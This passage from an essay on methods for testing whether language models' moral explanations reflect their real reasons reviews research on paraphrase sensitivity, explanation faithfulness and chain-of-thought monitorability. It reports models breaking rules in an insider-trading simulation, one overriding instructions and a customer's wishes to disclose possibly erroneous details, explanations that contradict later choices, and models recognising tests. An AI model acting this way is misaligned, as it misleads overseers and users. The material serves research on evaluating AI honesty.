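Here *n* is the number of answers to one prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the model always answers a given prompt the same way, and 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred answers to one prompt give about as much information as two independent answers. Five answers to each of twenty unrelated prompts, also a hundred in total, give about as much as 33.

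Libert and colleagues found that, for several models, the spread in results between paraphrases of a scenario was about ten times the sampling error from running one wording 100 times. A researcher who reported only the sampling error would make the result look precise, even though another wording could have given a very different one.

Whether a model follows rules can also depend on its settings. In an insider-trading simulation, Libert and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 percent at 0.6. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful, since both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs.

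Paraphrasing the landlord's request isn't enough either, because a model may have learned something specific to landlords. The researcher also needs false deadlines in other settings, such as a shop's false claim to have two coats left or a charity's invented closing date for donations. In Libert and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 overall in a chemical leak scenario but only 0.21 in one about a financial company's data policy. The score combines four measures, including stability across paraphrases and recognising when the dilemma has gone away.

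### When the lofty answer is wrong

The experiment with the chemical leak and the data policy is the closest existing version of the combined test. Libert and colleagues separately varied the wording, the stakes and the wishes of the people involved, running each model 10,500 times across three scenarios. In the remaining scenario, a support agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The cost to the customer clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's choice. It recommended the plan in 96 percent of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in 2 percent when it was half her monthly pension.

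In the data policy scenario, a customer asked what information the company collected. The agent's instructions were to link to the online policy and give details only if necessary. Sonnet gave the details almost every time. In another version, the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Nobody then had a good reason to want details from the agent, but transcripts show that Sonnet still insisted on giving them.

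This kind of case is useful because a noble-sounding answer no longer serves its usual purpose. Transparency normally helps customers by giving them correct information, but here the information might have been wrong. Sonnet kept disclosing it anyway, which suggests that something other than the customer's interests drove its behaviour. It may have learned to favour openness in all circumstances, or it may have inferred that the company was hiding something. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could have the customer confirm the errors independently.

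The experiment can rule out considerations that don't affect a model's choice, but it wasn't designed to test stated reasons. Libert and colleagues recorded the models' choices but didn't systematically compare them with the reasons the models gave. To test sincerity with this method, researchers would first collect a model's reason and then change the fact it cites.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining confirmatory and adversarial tests. A confirmatory test could check that the model still refuses to write the landlord's letter when he asks more tactfully. Asking for a letter with a true deadline is an adversarial test, because a model that only imitates concern for tenants can be expected to refuse that too. Both tests are necessary, since a model that refused everything would pass the confirmatory test and one that wrote every letter would pass the adversarial one.

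### Does the model notice what matters?

A model can hardly refuse because a deadline is false if it hasn't recognized that the deadline is false. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested this earlier step in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They asked six models to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people in each of two experiments then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

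The first experiment used short published dilemmas, in which almost every detail matters. Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than members of the public did. The second used new stories with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail, and three models did worse than the public. The researchers estimate that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53 percent of the time in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second.

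Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy dilemmas overstate models' moral abilities. This is plausible, but the stories in the second experiment were also new to the models, so the irrelevant detail may not explain the whole drop. The researchers also used the best of several human answers to each story, but only the first answer from each model. Moral philosophers did no better than the public, so the assessors may not have been good at recognising moral skill. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and Lazar found that newer models list most of the considerations that philosophers do, but they tested the models on tidy dilemmas.

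Snoswell and colleagues argue that a neatly packaged dilemma leaves the model very little to work out for itself. This is a good reason to hide the landlord's admission among his other messages. If the model still refuses to write the letter, it has at least picked out something in those messages. If it writes the letter, the researcher should ask it separately whether anyone else has applied, because it may have missed the admission rather than ignored it.

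Testing what a model notices can explain some failures that would otherwise look like insincerity, but it can't show that the model uses what it notices.

### Can the model defend its reason?

A researcher can question the model about its argument instead of changing the facts. Henselmans and colleagues did this with 200 dilemmas, using the same nine models as Libert and colleagues, so the two sets of results are easy to compare. GPT-5.4 had the best-rated defences and failed on some criterion in only 1 percent of cases, but it had the lowest overall score in the three simulated jobs. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that a model able to defend a verdict may not be able to keep it stable.

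GPT-5.4 was also one of the two judges, which may have helped it. But the other judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did badly, failing at least one criterion in 54.8 percent of cases and coming third in the simulated jobs. Its defences failed mostly because it qualified its claims under questioning. Someone who sincerely holds a view may also qualify it after hearing a good objection, so the scoring can favour a confident advocate over an honest one.

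When questioned, some models contradicted or abandoned their original argument, in 2.1 percent of cases. A defence like that can't be a good account of a settled reason. A coherent defence rules out much less, because it could accompany any of the four processes behind the landlord's refusal.

Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the models' main arguments in their reasoning before a verdict and 16 percent in their justifications afterwards. A researcher who reads only the replies may therefore think that consequences matter more to the models than their reasoning suggests. In the landlord's case, she should test a reason from the chain of thought as well as the one in the reply, if she can see both.

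### Do explanations help predict the next choice?

An accurate explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do when the facts change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts how it will answer a similar question, usually with one or two details changed. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

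score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them. Explanations then score 30 percent, because they raise accuracy by 9 of the 30 points it could have gained.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors anticipate its answers, with scores between 11 and 37 percent. This is good evidence that the explanations are informative. Random variation in the answers limits the maximum score, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. For example, one Qwen model scored 35.6 percent, while a predictor given the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 percent.

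The average score was 43 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group of people or another. At least in this artificial setting, a model's explanation of one choice evidently does little to help an observer predict its next one.

To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, and the borrowed ones provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which was consistent across model families, as a sign of self-knowledge. But the result also resembles Nisbett and Wilson's point about people, that an onlooker could often have given the same explanation.

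In the most striking failure, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should keep going and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to keep going, citing the principle of not taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

If the principle had decided the first case, it should have decided the second. But each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain some of the inconsistency. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* finds that very subtle changes to the labels in such dilemmas can alter what researchers conclude about a model's preferences. It would take many runs with different labels and wordings to conclude that GPT-5.2 favored sparing women.

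Across all subjects, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. An average score can hide such cases, which is a problem for anyone relying on a single explanation. An explanation, like norm-citing language in general, can also predict a choice without stating what caused it. The test comes closest to measuring sincerity when it changes the detail the model cited.

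### What could still fool the test

Evaluation awareness affects all of these methods, because a model that recognises a test may also recognise what it measures. Making the private version realistic reduces the risk, but researchers can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test. Developers have an advantage because they could compare the results with refusals of real requests.

A model may also have trained on published tests. If its developers rewarded it for writing letters when the tenant was in on the joke, it might have learned only that the word "joke" makes a letter acceptable. To find out, researchers need unpublished scenarios that remove the harm in unfamiliar ways. For example, the letter might be for a letting agents' training course, so that no tenant receives it.

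Asking for a reason can also change the model's choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking models to explain themselves can make their answers less accurate. The researcher should include runs in which the model chooses without being asked for a reason, and check that its refusal rate is roughly the same with and without the request.

Written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a valuable but fragile opportunity to spot a model's intention to misbehave. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Outsiders also may not be able to read a model's written reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues had to leave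 GPT-5.4 out of their analysis of reasoning because OpenAI encrypts that model's reasoning.

Comparing choices avoids this problem because the researcher needs only the requests and the answers. She loses some information about intermediate steps, but she can still find out whether the answers change when the deadline is false.

### How much each kind of evidence excludes

The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest, assuming that the model does well.

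| Evidence | What it mostly excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The combined test in many new scenarios | Reactions to wording, obvious signs of a test, and general bans | Hidden test recognition, or a motive that changes along with the harm |
| Changing the cited fact in one scenario | That the fact makes no difference there | A lucky wording, or a learned exception |
| Explanations that predict later choices | That explanations carry no information about choices | Phrases that accompany choices without causing them |
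| A defence that survives questioning | An argument that collapses or contradicts itself | A good argument for a choice made on other grounds |
| Noticing the relevant features | That the model missed the harm | That it noticed the harm and ignored it |
| Norm-citing language alone | Almost nothing | All four processes |

Fear of a lawsuit is one motive that changes with the harm. Activation steering could strengthen the combined test, but steering alone would be weaker evidence because it doesn't show how a model normally chooses.

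The ranking of evidence can change when a model fails a test. If GPT-5.2 reliably swerved after the swap, that would be strong evidence against the principle it gave, though from only one scenario. Going straight both times would have been much weaker evidence for the principle, because a model that always chose the first option listed might have done the same.
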